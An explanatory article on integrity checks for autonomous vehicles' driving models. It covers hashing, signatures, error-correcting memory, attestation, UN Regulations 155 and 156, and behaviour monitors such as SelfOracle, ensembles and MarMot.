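# Self-monitoring in autonomous vehicles: integrity checks on driving models, traffic reports and fleet records

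## What is checked, and where the model's outputs go

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle that steers, accelerates and brakes without a human driver for some or all of a trip. Its driving model is a trained neural network, or a set of them, that turns readings from cameras and other sensors into a planned path or control commands. Self-monitoring means testing, while the vehicle is in service, whether the driving model, its behaviour and its data can still be trusted. Each of these tests is called an integrity check, and a component that observes the model and raises an alarm is called a monitor.

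Manufacturers test a model before they release it, but there are reasons to check it again afterwards. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 works, describes monitoring as an extension of testing, because no test programme can cover every situation that a learned system will meet, and small changes in its surroundings can degrade its output. Vehicles also need these checks because the copy of the model in the car's memory can change after the tests, through a hardware fault or because someone changed it.

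The model's outputs go to the actuators, traffic servers and the manufacturer's fleet database. The actuators are the motors and valves that move the steering and apply the brakes, and they respond within a fraction of a second. Traffic servers are off-board systems that collect reports from many vehicles to estimate traffic, warn of hazards or control signals. The fleet database stores driving logs, incident records and performance figures, and engineers train later driving models on some of this data. A wrong steering command can cause a crash immediately. A wrong report misleads other people's vehicles, and a wrong record may do no harm until an update spreads its effect to the whole fleet.

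### One second of driving

A car driving through a town at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres per second. *FaultGene* (2026), a work on testing driving software on vehicle computers, describes a test-bench computer with realistic processing rates. It processes up to six camera streams at 10 frames per second and produces 100 control commands per second. With six cameras, a computer running at these rates processes 60 images and produces 100 commands while the car travels those 14 metres.

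The driving model turns each set of images into an estimate of the lane lines, the distance and speed of the vehicles ahead, and a path for the car. A controller converts the path into a steering angle and an acceleration and sends them over the vehicle's internal network to the actuators. New images arrive only ten times a second, so the controller issues about ten commands from each path. One corrupted path can spoil all ten while the car travels 1.4 metres, but this often does no harm if the next path is sound. If the fault is in the model's weights, the numbers set by training, the next path may be wrong too.

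During the same second the car also reports on itself. The May 2026 version of ETSI's *TS 103 900*, a European standard, specifies one such report, the Cooperative Awareness Message, which contains the vehicle's time, position, motion and active systems. A vehicle sends between one and ten of these messages per second. Within those limits it sends a new one when its heading has changed by more than 4 degrees, its position by more than 4 metres or its speed by more than 0.5 metres per second. At a steady 14 metres per second the car covers 4 metres in just under 0.3 seconds, so it sends about three messages per second. If it brakes hard, it meets the speed condition sooner than the position condition, and the rate can rise to ten.

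These messages go by radio to stations within direct range, which must not forward them. Vehicles send uploads to a traffic server separately, in formats that differ between operators, but these also report where the vehicle is and what it is doing. A positioning component, not the driving model, supplies the location and speed, so a report can give a false position even when the driving model is sound. The driving model's plan can be included in an optional field for the predicted path.

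The log is the last of the three outputs. An onboard recorder stores video, sensor readings and the messages between components, and the car later uploads a selection to the fleet database. That selection will probably include a second of hard braking but may never include an uneventful one. *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, a 2021 report by Dede, Naydenov and colleagues for two European Union bodies, notes that cars send data in particular from situations in which the model was highly uncertain. This is a sensible way to find hard cases, but a model that is confident when it is wrong will trigger few uploads of its own errors.

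### The way back into the car

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the American robotaxi company uses its driving logs to improve the model in its cars. A separate model, the Critic, searches the logs and flags poor driving. Waymo then generates better behaviour for the same events and trains the driving model on it. The revised model drives in a simulator, where the Critic verifies the correction, and Waymo installs it in the cars only after a safety review. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), the company applies twelve acceptance criteria to safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new vehicle types.

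The simulator has to respond to what the car does. Waymo (2026) explains that replaying a recording is not enough, because the recorded traffic moves the same way whatever the new model does. In a closed-loop simulation, the surrounding vehicles react to the car, so a swerve or a late brake affects what happens next.

These are Waymo's own accounts of its process. The driving model, the simulator and the Critic all derive from the same underlying model. Waymo presents this as a strength, but a gap in the shared model could affect the driving, the simulated test and the verdict on that test, and then none of the three would expose it.

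### Where corruption can enter

Data or software can go wrong at seven points in the circuit from sensor to update. Several of the accidental examples below are adapted from *The Role of Integrity Monitoring in Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Nayak and Barth, 2025), which lists accidental faults in vehicle positioning, from ageing sensors to wrong configurations. Most of the deliberate examples follow attack scenarios from Dede and colleagues. The row on weights draws on *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which studies bit flips, changes of a stored 0 to 1 or 1 to 0.

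| Entry point | Accidental example | Deliberate example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor input | Satellite signals bounce off buildings and shift the measured position | Someone alters a speed sign, and the car reads 85 mph where the limit is 35 |
| Stored weights | Cosmic radiation or low voltage flips bits in memory | An intruder flips bits in the model while it runs |
| Computation | A software bug combines readings from different moments | An intruder alters the description of the surroundings before the planner receives it |
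| Command | Delay on the internal network makes a brake command arrive late | An acceleration command replaces a braking command |
| Outgoing report | A clock error attaches the wrong time to a correct position | A sender reports a traffic jam that does not exist |
| Stored record | A wrong setting files a trip under the wrong software version | Staged events lead reviewers to label a near-copy of a stop sign as "do not stop" |
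| Returning update | The manufacturer ships a model built for a different camera layout | An intruder sends a rogue model from the manufacturer's own server |

Some of these attacks spread much further than others. Dede and colleagues rate the risk of a cascade as low for an altered road sign, which affects only the cars that pass it. They rate it as medium for the staged events, a form of data poisoning, and as high for the rogue update, which can reach an entire fleet at once. They also rate the risk as high for an attack on a single car's internal network if the intruder came in over the internet, because the same break-in will work on every car with the same weakness.

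Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Potential Sources of Sensor Data Anomalies for Autonomous Vehicles*, trace anomalies to failed components, surroundings that a healthy sensor cannot cope with, cyber-attacks, and defects in the sensors themselves. These categories follow the safety standards for road vehicles. Several of them can produce the same symptom, so the data behind an alarm usually do not identify the cause. The cause still matters to a designer because, as Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026) point out in *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*, additional sensors help against random disturbance but not against an attacker who knows the sensor and targets it.

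### Three questions that need separate answers

Anyone who checks a vehicle in service is asking one of these:

- Is this the approved model?
- Is it behaving normally?
- Are its data true?

A car can use hashes and digital signatures to check that its model file is the one the manufacturer approved. A hash is a short, fixed-length value that a public function computes from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, and for practical purposes any change, even of one bit, gives a different one. If the manufacturer records the approved model's hash, the car can compute the hash of its own model and compare the two. This check fails if an intruder can replace the recorded hash along with the model. A digital signature addresses this problem. The manufacturer computes the signature from the hash with a secret private key, and the car verifies it with the matching public key.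 A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file.

A valid signature does not show that the file should have been signed. In Dede and colleagues' rogue-update scenario, the vehicles accept the model because the request comes from a legitimate server. If the intruder can also use the signing key, the signature will be valid.

Normal behaviour is harder to establish. Naveed and colleagues note that correct labels are often unavailable in service, so monitors rely on substitutes, such as a shift in the inputs or in the pattern of predictions. The truth of data is a separate question, since a position report is true if the car was at the reported place at the reported time, whatever software was driving.

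If an update fails, a car may keep running a model that the manufacturer has withdrawn. The car then fails the hash comparison, even though it drives smoothly and reports its position correctly. Bit flips can also change a model without causing obvious driving errors. When Zhao, Zhang and colleagues flipped two randomly chosen bits in a driving model, none of the simulated drives ended in a collision. A monitor of driving behaviour would have had little to detect, although the model no longer matched the approved one.

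Another car has an unmodified copy of the approved model and enters thick fog. If the training data contained no such fog, this is an out-of-distribution input, and the planned path may start to wander. The model's hash still matches, and the car's position reports may still be correct.

A third car has the approved model and uses its camera to stay in its lane, but reflected satellite signals shift its estimated position to a parallel street. The model passes the hash comparison and the car drives normally, yet every report places it on the wrong road. Signing the reports does not help, because a signature shows who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way, not whether the position in it is correct.

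Even true data can mislead. If a car brakes hard for a shadow and correctly reports when and where it braked, a traffic server that infers an obstacle from the report is wrong.

Tsai and colleagues compare hashes to detect changes in model weights and configuration files, and they compare the vehicle's behaviour with a model of normal behaviour to find problems that hashes cannot detect.

### Two senses of model-based self-monitoring

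The phrase "model-based self-monitoring" covers two techniques, in which the word "model" refers to different things.

*CARIL* (2025) describes a driving model that assesses its own confidence. The network predicts a steering angle and also produces a distribution of confidence, which the system uses to correct the steering. The tests consisted of ten trials on each of three route types in one simulated town, in clear noon weather and with the brakes disabled. They can show that the mechanism works in easy conditions, but they provide little evidence about how it would work at night, in fog or with a damaged model. Because the confidence comes from the same network as the steering angle, a fault that corrupts one can corrupt the other. High confidence is therefore weak evidence that the model is working properly, although low confidence is still a useful warning.

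The other technique uses a reference model, a separate model of normal behaviour or vehicle motion that predicts what sensors should measure. The difference between prediction and measurement is the residual. A simple reference model for steering treats the car as having one front and one rear wheel and predicts its rate of turn:

ω = (v / L) · tan δ

Here v is the speed, L the distance between the axles and δ the angle of the front wheels. At 14 metres per second, with 2.8 metres between the axles and the wheels turned by 2 degrees, the car should turn at about 10 degrees per second. If the motion sensor measures 6, the residual is 4 degrees per second, which points to ice on the road, a faulty actuator or a faulty motion sensor. Zhao, Fang and colleagues observe that the technique needs little live data, but it needs an explicit model of how inputs lead to outputs. This particular reference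 model cannot detect a dangerous steering decision. If the driving model steers the car into oncoming traffic, the residual is zero because the car turned exactly as the wheels directed it.

In the notation of Tsai and colleagues, a function f(s, M) scores an observation s from 0 to 1 by comparing it with a stored model M of normal behaviour. The monitor raises an alarm when f(s, M) exceeds a threshold T. A false alarm is an alarm when nothing is wrong, a miss is a fault that raises no alarm, and detection delay is the time from the start of a corruption to the alarm. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but more misses, and it tends to lengthen the delay for faults that build up slowly.

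Rates need a unit, such as false alarms per inference (a single run of the model) or per hour of driving. At ten inferences per second, one false alarm in 100,000 inferences amounts to one every 2.8 hours of driving.

### Integrity in navigation

Navigation engineers had to state such quantities long before driving models existed. Nayak and Barth recount that integrity monitoring emerged alongside satellite positioning in aviation in the 1980s. Integrity there means the trust a user can place in a navigation system's performance. The classic method compares the measured distances to the satellites with the distances expected from the receiver's computed position, and treats a large difference as a sign of a faulty satellite. It needs signals from at least five satellites, one more than a position fix requires.

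The alert limit is the largest position error that an operation can tolerate before the system must issue an alert. Since the true error is unknown in service, the system computes a protection level, an upper bound on the error at a stated confidence, and declares the position unavailable when this bound exceeds the alert limit. Integrity risk is the probability that the true error exceeds the alert limit without an alert. In an example from Nayak and Barth, roadside lidar, a laser-based distance sensor, tracks a vehicle with a protection level of 0.4 metres and an alert limit of 1.5 metres. Something partly hides the vehicle, and the true error jumps to 1.0 metre. The information is now misleading because the error exceeds the protection level, though it is still within the alert limit. If the error passed 1.5 metres while the protection level stayed at 0.4, the system would be producing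 what is called hazardously misleading information, and would keep treating the position as safe after the car had left its lane.

Time to alert is the longest permissible wait for an alert, but sources differ on when the wait begins. Nayak and Barth count from the occurrence of the fault. Zabalegui et al., in *A Review of the Evolution of the Integrity Methods Applied in GNSS*, count from the moment the error crosses the threshold. If a fault makes a position estimate drift by 0.1 metres per second, the alert limit is 1.5 metres and the alert comes 17 seconds after the fault, the wait is 17 seconds counted from the fault but 2 seconds counted from the crossing. Detection delay corresponds to the longer figure. Anyone comparing two monitors needs to know which figure each maker measured.

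Cars need different limits on position error from aircraft. Reid, Pandey and colleagues (2019), a group at Ford, derive them from the vehicle's length and width and the geometry of the road, so that the car stays in its lane. The European Space Agency's *Integrity applied to cars* (2020) describes how the agency stretched aviation's circular zone into a lozenge around the car, because collisions ahead and behind pose a greater risk than sideways ones. A driving model is harder to bound than a position, because a poor decision to overtake has no error in metres. A designer therefore has to choose what to limit, such as the distance to the car in front or the departure from a safe path, before setting a time to alert.

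### Protecting all three recipients

Published work protects the recipients of the model's outputs separately. Tsai and colleagues propose defences for every layer of the vehicle, from the driver's controls to its communications, but their experiments on a scale-model research car cover only blinding a depth camera and tampering with perception software. Waymo describes a review of each update and a separate onboard layer that verifies the model's planned paths. ETSI provides for signatures on messages between vehicles. None of them describes one system that protects the actuators, traffic servers and fleet database together, although a manufacturer may well operate one without publishing it.

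The gaps between the pieces matter because detection takes time. Suppose a monitor takes two seconds to detect a corrupted model and then hands control to a fallback, a simpler function that brings the car to a safe state. By then, the car in the town example has issued 200 commands, sent about six status messages and logged two seconds of faulty driving. The fallback handles the commands that follow, but the traffic server and the fleet database will treat the earlier messages and log entries as sound unless the same alarm also marks them as suspect.

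## Checking that the car runs the approved model

A manufacturer can check whether a car is running the approved model more exactly than whether it drives normally or reports truthfully, because the approved model is a fixed sequence of bits and any other sequence is wrong. But each check covers only part of the time between the model's release and its use on the road, so the manufacturer needs several.

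### From the manufacturer to the car

When engineers approve a model, the manufacturer hashes it and signs the hash. The signature should cover the configuration files as well as the weights. One of these files converts the network's numbered outputs into names such as "pedestrian" or "stop sign", and someone who edits it can make the car misidentify objects without changing the weights. Signing takes a fraction of a second. Most of the work is in protecting the private key, which manufacturers usually keep in a hardware module that never releases it.

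A signature protects the model only after signing, and only while the key stays secret. *UN Regulation No. 155* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025), an international rule on vehicle cybersecurity, lists threats including software altered before an intact update process delivers it and stolen keys that allow an invalid update.

The car verifies an update's signature before installing it, which catches files that someone altered or a bad connection damaged in transit. An old model still has a valid signature, so this check does not stop attacks that put older software back into a vehicle, which Regulation 155 also lists. A car can block these attacks with a counter that only increases and records the lowest version it may install. The drawback is that when a new model drives badly, the manufacturer can return to the old one only by releasing it under a higher version number.

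An update can also fail halfway. According to a summary by the engineering company Intecs Solutions (2021), the UN rules for over-the-air updates require the vehicle to have enough power before an update starts and to restore its functions if the update fails. A common design has two storage areas and installs the new software in the spare one. This needs twice the storage, and after a failure the car keeps running the old model until someone notices.

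### At start-up

Secure boot checks the software each time the computer starts. A small program in read-only memory verifies the signature of the next program before starting it, that program verifies the one after it, and so on up to the driving software. Tsai and colleagues list secure boot among the defences for a vehicle's control layer but did not test it. Secure boot catches altered software in storage, including changes deep in the operating system that later checks could miss. It adds some start-up time, and workshops need signed software for replacement parts. It does not catch flaws in properly signed software or changes made after start-up. The chain of checks can also omit the model file, because it is data, not a program, so the designer has to include it explicitly.

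The driving software then loads the model into working memory, and it should hash the copy it will use. If it hashes the file in storage and then reads the file again to load it, the file can change between the two reads. Vehicle computers also often convert a model into a form that suits their processor, with fewer bits per weight. The converted model has a different hash, so the manufacturer should convert the model before signing it.

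The time the check takes depends on the size of the model. If the weights take up 500 megabytes and the computer hashes 2 gigabytes per second, the check adds a quarter of a second to startup. It does not protect against later changes, and a robotaxi may drive for many hours between starts.

### Repeated hashing and the QCar experiment

A car can repeat the hash while it drives. Tsai and colleagues tested this on a Quanser QCar, a scale-model research car. The car's computer calculated a SHA-256 hash of the weights and configuration files of YOLOv8, a network that detects objects in images. Every 1, 3 or 5 seconds, it compared the result with a trusted value stored in a protected location. If the two didn't match, it logged the time, switched to a previously verified backup perception module, and restored the trusted files. It returned to the main module once the hashes matched again, without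 a restart.

The researchers tampered with the software five times under each condition, at speeds from 0.5 to 1.75 metres per second, and the system detected every change. In their published timeline, the tampering began at 25.00 seconds, the alarm came within 0.030 seconds, and restoration took 0.002 seconds. In another drive, at about 0.33 metres per second, they tampered with the software at 10 seconds, and the car still stopped at a stop sign at 20 seconds.

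The perfect detection rate adds little information, because a hash comparison will find every change that is still present when it runs. The delay matters more, but 0.030 seconds cannot be typical of a check that runs at most once a second. If the tampering came at random moments, checks every second would detect it after about half a second on average, and only about 3% of alarms would come within 0.030 seconds. The tampering probably began just before a scheduled check. Checks every 1 or 5 seconds, starting at zero, would include one at exactly 25 seconds.

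The experiment also does not show how well the method works on a full-size car. At 1.75 metres per second, the QCar covers less than 9 metres in five seconds, while a car in town covers about 70. The researchers tampered with the model and its configuration files but report no tests with bit flips in working memory. They acknowledge that a vehicle with dozens of software modules may be unable to hash all of them frequently, and suggest hashing only the safety-critical files, at staggered times or after events such as an update or a restart. Hashing after events takes less computation, but bit flips occur without such events, so timed checks are still necessary.

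### How long a corruption can last

Suppose a hash run starts every T seconds, takes h seconds to read the whole model, and the switch to the backup takes r seconds. In the worst case, the first part of the model changes just after a run has read it. That run ends with a match. The next run starts up to T seconds after the change and reports the mismatch only when it finishes, so the corruption can last for

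t = T + h + r

as long as h is no longer than T. The table applies this to the 500-megabyte model, with h = 0.25 seconds and an assumed r of 0.05 seconds, in a car that travels at 14 metres per second and issues 100 commands per second.

| Interval T | Longest corruption | Distance travelled | Commands issued | Share of time spent hashing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 5.30 s | 74 m | 530 | 5% |
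| 3 s | 3.30 s | 46 m | 330 | 8% |
| 1 s | 1.30 s | 18 m | 130 | 25% |
| 0.5 s | 0.80 s | 11 m | 80 | 50% |
| 0.25 s | 0.55 s | 8 m | 55 | 100% |

Even constant hashing can let a corrupted model drive for more than half a second before detecting it. If the safety analysis allows only 0.3 seconds, the designer needs faster hardware or a different check.

Hashing each layer separately can save time, because the computer can raise the alarm before it has read the whole model. *Crossfire* (2025), a defence for networks that process graphs, stores a 4-byte hash for each layer, so it can also identify which layer changed. A random change has about a 1 in 4 billion chance of leaving a 4-byte hash the same. That is low enough for detecting accidental changes, but an intruder can try billions of variations until one matches.

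A faster hash function also helps. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) argues that bit flips change too few bits to require a cryptographic hash, so a faster function such as xxHash3 is sufficient. A car still needs a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 if an intruder might replace its model file. The paper also proposes checking stored data at every use, which would eliminate the interval. However, a driving model uses its weights ten times a second, so a hash that takes a quarter of a second is too slow to run at every use.

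Repeated hashing misses a change that someone reverses before the next check. It also fails if an intruder controls the hashing program, so this program should run on a separate security processor.

### Memory that corrects its own errors

Error-correcting memory repairs bit flips as the processor reads the data, without waiting for the next hash run. It stores check bits with each word of data. The usual code, SECDED (single error correction, double error detection), corrects one flipped bit per word and detects two.

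Each check bit records whether a group of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. The groups overlap so that each bit in the word belongs to a different combination of them. When one bit flips, only the checks for its groups fail, which identifies the bit, and the memory flips it back. Another check covers the whole word. It fails after one flip but passes after two, while some of the group checks still fail, which reveals a double error. The memory cannot repair a double error because several pairs of bits could have caused the same pattern. Three flips can produce the same pattern as a single error, and the memory may then flip a correct bit and report the error as corrected.

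The memory can correct two flipped bits if they are in different words, because each word then contains only one error. A 500-megabyte model fills 62.5 million words of 64 bits, so two random flips share a word about once in 60 million cases. Such a memory would almost certainly have corrected the two random flips that Zhao, Zhang and colleagues injected into a driving model. These odds do not apply to an attacker who chooses the bits, or to a single particle that changes several neighbouring cells. A SECDED memory typically needs 8 check bits for every 64 bits of data, or 12.5% more storage.

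Raji, Zaree and Soroush (2025), in *An ECC-based Fault Tolerance Approach for DNNs*, respond to double errors by setting the affected weight to zero. A flip in a high-order bit can make a weight enormous, while zeroing it removes only one small contribution. On a small network that reads handwritten digits, with one bit in ten flipped, this raised accuracy by more than 300% compared with SECDED alone, but required 47.5% more chip area. That error rate is far higher than healthy memory would produce. A network with a zeroed weight is no longer the approved model, so the car should log the event and reload the weights.

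### Codes hidden in the weights

Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, avoid the extra storage by hiding the check bits inside the network. They measure which layers are most affected by bit flips and protect the high-order bits of those layers. They put the check bits in the low-order bits of layers that tolerate small changes. In the stronger of their two codes, 88 check bits protect every 48 bits of data and can correct up to 12 flips. A secret key determines which weights share a group, so an attacker can't easily concentrate flips in one group. After 500 chosen flips had reduced an image classifier's accuracy to 10.1%, the weaker code restored it to 94.9%.

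Rahaman and colleagues report that accuracy stays within about one percentage point of normal when up to 12% of the bits flip, but their detailed results show larger losses. Between error rates of 1% and 12%, the classifier ResNet-18 lost about 2 points of accuracy on small photographs, Swin-T lost about 3 and ViT-B/16 lost nearly 8. The researchers also assumed that no errors occur in the layers that hold the check bits. If 12% of the check bits flipped as well, a group of 136 bits would contain about 16 errors on average, more than the code can correct.

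The same work includes a hardware checker that inspects the weights on their way from memory to the processor. It adds 0.41% to the area of a small accelerator chip and causes no delay. The checker only detects errors, and a version that also corrected them made wrong repairs without warning in 44 to 47% of the blocks with more errors than it could handle. The researchers evaluated the codes on image and language benchmarks, not on driving. Because the check bits change the weights, a manufacturer using such a code has to embed them before it hashes and signs the model.

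Neither SECDED nor a hash of the weights detects a mistake in the arithmetic. Lu, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Brain Damage*, address both kinds of error by adjusting the weights so that they satisfy an equation. A layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix H to produce outputs y = Hx. If the last row of H equals the negative of the sum of all the other rows, the outputs add up to zero for every input:

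y₁ + y₂ + … + yₚ = 0

The car can therefore check each layer at every inference by adding up its outputs. If the sum is not zero, a program searches for the smallest set of errors that would explain the result and subtracts them, which takes much longer than the check. On a digit-reading network, the method repaired up to 210 wrong weights among about 200,000 in one layer with almost no loss of accuracy. On a network for small photographs, it did the same for 210 of the 5,120 weights in the last layer. These are small tests. On a real processor, rounding would keep the sum slightly away from zero, so the check would need a tolerance and would miss errors smaller than that.

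### Tests with known inputs

Another way to test the arithmetic is to give the model an input whose correct output is already on record. Assaderaghi and Joye (2023) describe this in *Method for preventing the extraction of a machine learning model*, a patent for the chip maker NXP. They train the model to give a particular output for an invalid input that would never occur in normal use. During operation, the system feeds the model this input and treats any other output as a sign of tampering.

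Such a test exercises the weights, the converted code and the processor together. It can reveal a faulty arithmetic unit even when every hash matches, and it works on chips where other programs cannot read the weights. One test image per second adds less than 2% to the load of a computer that already processes 60 camera images per second. The software must keep the test output from reaching the steering and brakes.

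The expected output on a test input does not prove that nobody has tampered with the model, although the patent's abstract claims it does. A changed weight may have no effect on that output but greatly alter how the model responds to a pedestrian at dusk. More test inputs make such a change easier to catch but cannot rule it out, and an intruder who knows the inputs can alter the model while keeping its outputs for them correct. Known-input tests therefore complement a hash, which detects any change to the weights but cannot detect a fault in the processor.

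### Proving the model to a server

Remote attestation lets a manufacturer check which software and driving model its cars are running. As the car starts, a security chip records the hash of each piece of software and of the model. A server later sends the car a new random number. The chip signs this number and the recorded hashes with a private key that never leaves the chip. The server then compares the hashes with its list of approved versions. The random number prevents an intruder from replaying an old answer.

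Attestation finds cars that missed an update or still run a withdrawn model, without relying on the car's own alarm. The manufacturer needs a security chip and a key in every car, plus an up-to-date list of approved hashes for every combination of hardware and software. The server cannot check a car that is out of radio contact. The car computes the reported hashes when it loads the model, so attestation misses a later bit flip unless the security chip also records repeated hashes.

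### What the UN rules require

Two United Nations regulations cover this area in the countries that apply them, which include the members of the European Union but not the United States. Regulation 155, including changes in force since 10 January 2025, requires manufacturers to run a cybersecurity management system and hold a certificate for it, valid for at most three years. For each vehicle type, the manufacturer must assess the risks, including every threat the regulation lists, put protections in place and test them. The approval authority also tests a vehicle. Once the cars are on the road, the manufacturer must keep monitoring them, be able to detect attacks from vehicle data and logs, and report at least once a year on whether the protections still work. The regulation sets no hashing interval or time limit for an alarm, so manufacturers have to derive these from their own risk assessments.

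Regulation 156 covers software updates. Its original text, *UN Regulation No 156* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021), requires manufacturers to record each update's purpose, the systems it may affect and confirmation that it passed verification and validation. If installing an update while driving would be unsafe, the manufacturer must ensure that nobody can drive the car during installation. A revision, the "01 series", became binding on 4 June 2026 (United Nations, *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU n° 156*, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2025), a website that follows vehicle regulation, describes it as an update of the rules on the RxSWIN, a number that identifies a vehicle's approved software. According to the site, certificates now have to state which series they apply to because the new rules may require changes to a manufacturer's update system.

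An inspector can use such a number to look up which software a car should have. It is weaker evidence than attestation, because a computer with altered software can still report the approved number. Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to protect the numbers against unauthorised changes but lets them choose the method.

Both sets of rules are still changing. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposed changes to GRVA/2026/27* reports that in September 2026 a UN working group approved a draft clarifying the scope of Regulation 155, with a final vote due in March 2027. The group also discussed adding software identification to other regulations, including those for braking, steering and automated lane keeping.

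### A bad model with a valid signature

All these checks compare the car's model with the one the manufacturer approved. If the approved model is bad, a car running an exact copy of it will still pass.

Suppose a manufacturer trains a model on the false stop-sign labels from Dede and colleagues' staged events. The test images contain no near-copy of a stop sign, so the model passes and the manufacturer signs it. Every car verifies the signature and loads the model. Every later hash matches, error-correcting memory preserves the harmful weights along with the rest, and the attestation server reports an approved version. The model also passes known-input tests if the manufacturer used it to generate the expected outputs.

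The verification and validation that Regulation 156 requires could catch the fault before release only if the tests include a sign of this kind. After release, the evidence has to come from how the car drives or from the history of its training data.

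## Monitoring the model's behaviour while it drives

A behaviour monitor can catch some faults in the approved model itself. The monitor has no correct steering angle to compare against during a drive, so it computes a score from something it can measure and raises an alarm when the score leaves the range that engineers recorded in normal driving.

Researchers have tried four main sources for this score: how well a second network can reconstruct the camera image, how far several driving models disagree, how the model responds to small changes in the image, and how large its internal signals are. The choice of source determines which faults the monitor can detect. Fog changes the images but not the model's weights, while bit flips change the weights and leave the images looking normal until the car has strayed from its usual path.

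### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from that code. Engineers train it on images from normal driving, so it rebuilds similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. A large difference between the original and the rebuilt image therefore suggests an out-of-distribution input.

Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, built a monitor called SelfOracle on this principle. Its score is the average squared difference between the original pixel values x and the rebuilt values x′:

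e = (1/N) · Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

N is the number of pixel values in the image. The monitor averages the error over several recent frames so that one odd frame does not trigger an alarm. To set the threshold, the researchers fitted a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive quantities, to the errors from normal driving. They then chose an acceptable false-alarm rate and set the threshold so that only that share of normal errors should exceed it. In their example, the fitted distribution has a mean of about 0.038, and a false-alarm rate of 1% gives a threshold of about 0.065.

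The SelfOracle monitor was tested with three lane-keeping models on three simulated tracks, at up to 30 mph, with darkness, rain, snow and fog added. It had to raise its alarm in a three-second window that ended more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. The best version, which used a variational autoencoder, predicted 77% of these events with the threshold set for 5% false alarms, and 56% with the threshold set for 1%. In normal conditions, it raised false alarms in 4.6% and 0.2% of windows, respectively. The paper's introduction gives a 1% false-alarm rate for the 77% figure, but its results table does not support that.

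An hour contains 1,200 such windows, so a false-alarm rate of 4.6% means about 55 false alarms an hour, and 0.2% means about two. In the altered weather, about seven in ten alarms at the looser setting were not followed by an accident. Performance fell only slightly when the researchers required a warning six seconds ahead. They advise caution about this result because the weather on their tracks worsened gradually and signs of trouble were present long before each crash.

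These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because the cars drove on simple tracks and the models only had to keep to the lane. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) adapted SelfOracle to NVIDIA's much newer Alpamayo 1.5 model, in a simulator that reconstructs scenes from real drives. People had labelled 9 of the model's planned paths as unsafe and 91 as safe. The version with the simplest autoencoder flagged 3 of the unsafe paths and 16 of the safe ones. The variational version, which had performed best in 2019, flagged none of the unsafe paths. On 15 more unsafe paths from hazardous scenes, the simplest version flagged one and the variational version flagged two.

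Yu and colleagues note that SelfOracle may do better in its original setting. But a model can also plan a dangerous path through an ordinary-looking street, and a monitor that checks only the images has no access to the plan.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of driving models that engineers train for the same task from different random starting weights. All of them process each image. They tend to agree on familiar scenes and to differ on unfamiliar ones, so the score is the standard deviation of their outputs:

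u = √( (1/M) · Σ (Oᵢ − Ō)² )

Here M is the number of models, Oᵢ the output of model i and Ō the average output. Suppose five of ten models steer 3 degrees left around an obstacle and five steer 3 degrees right. The average is zero, which would take the car straight into the obstacle. The average alone would hide the disagreement between the models, but the standard deviation of 3 degrees shows it.

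In *MARMOT* (2023), Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues tested a ten-model ensemble on a small four-wheeled robot that follows a taped lane indoors at up to 0.4 metres per second. They set the alarm threshold 10% above the highest score from seven normal laps. In some runs they disturbed the camera images with noise, blur or artificial fog. In others they used faulty models trained with wrong steering labels, noisy images or a badly chosen learning rate. All of these runs ended with the robot off the track. On the two circuits, the ensemble raised an alarm in 31% and 37% of the runs with disturbed images, and in 53% and 33% of the runs with faulty models.

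When the driving model was faulty, all ten members had the same kind of training fault, which may explain why the ensemble missed so many. Ten models that learn from the same wrong labels can agree on the same wrong angle. A bit flip in a single member is easier to find, because if one model's output jumps by 10 degrees while the other nine agree, the standard deviation rises to 3 degrees.

Running ten models also takes about ten times as much computation as running one. Monte Carlo dropout stores only one model and runs it repeatedly, each time with a random selection of its neurons switched off. But Ayerdi and colleagues ran the model sixteen times per image, which takes at least as much computation as running ten models once. The method also missed all of the robot's runs with disturbed images.

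### Consistency under changes that should not matter

MarMot, the monitor that Ayerdi and colleagues proposed, needs only one extra run per check. It changes the camera image in a way whose effect on the correct answer is known in advance, then runs the model on the changed image. A slightly darker road calls for the same steering angle, and a mirrored road calls for the opposite one. For the mirror check the score is

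u = |−s − s′|

where s is the steering angle for the original image and s′ the angle for the mirrored one. If the model steers 5 degrees left on the original and 3 degrees right on the mirror image, the score is 2 degrees. The vehicle never acts on the second angle. MarMot combines the last ten scores, with more weight on recent ones, and uses the same threshold rule as the ensemble.

The researchers tried five changes: less brightness, more contrast, added noise, blur and mirroring. They repeated the comparison in the simulator from the SelfOracle work. The table gives the share of failures for which each monitor raised an alarm. The robot's results cover both circuits.

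| Monitor | Robot, disturbed images | Robot, faulty model | Simulator, bad weather or darkness | Simulator, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MarMot, mirrored image | 35% / 65% | 100% / 100% | 54% | 43% |
| MarMot, more contrast | 6% / 4% | 77% / 77% | 17% | 88% |
| Ensemble of ten | 31% / 37% | 53% / 33% | 26% | 22% |
| SelfOracle, variational | 9% / 10% | 0% / 0% | 100% | 79% |

The ranking of the monitors changes with the setting. On the robot, the mirror check caught every faulty model and SelfOracle caught none, but in the simulator SelfOracle did better on both kinds of failure. SelfOracle probably caught faulty models in the simulator because they steered the car to positions with unfamiliar views. A designer therefore has to repeat the comparison on the vehicle in question rather than pick a monitor from such a table.

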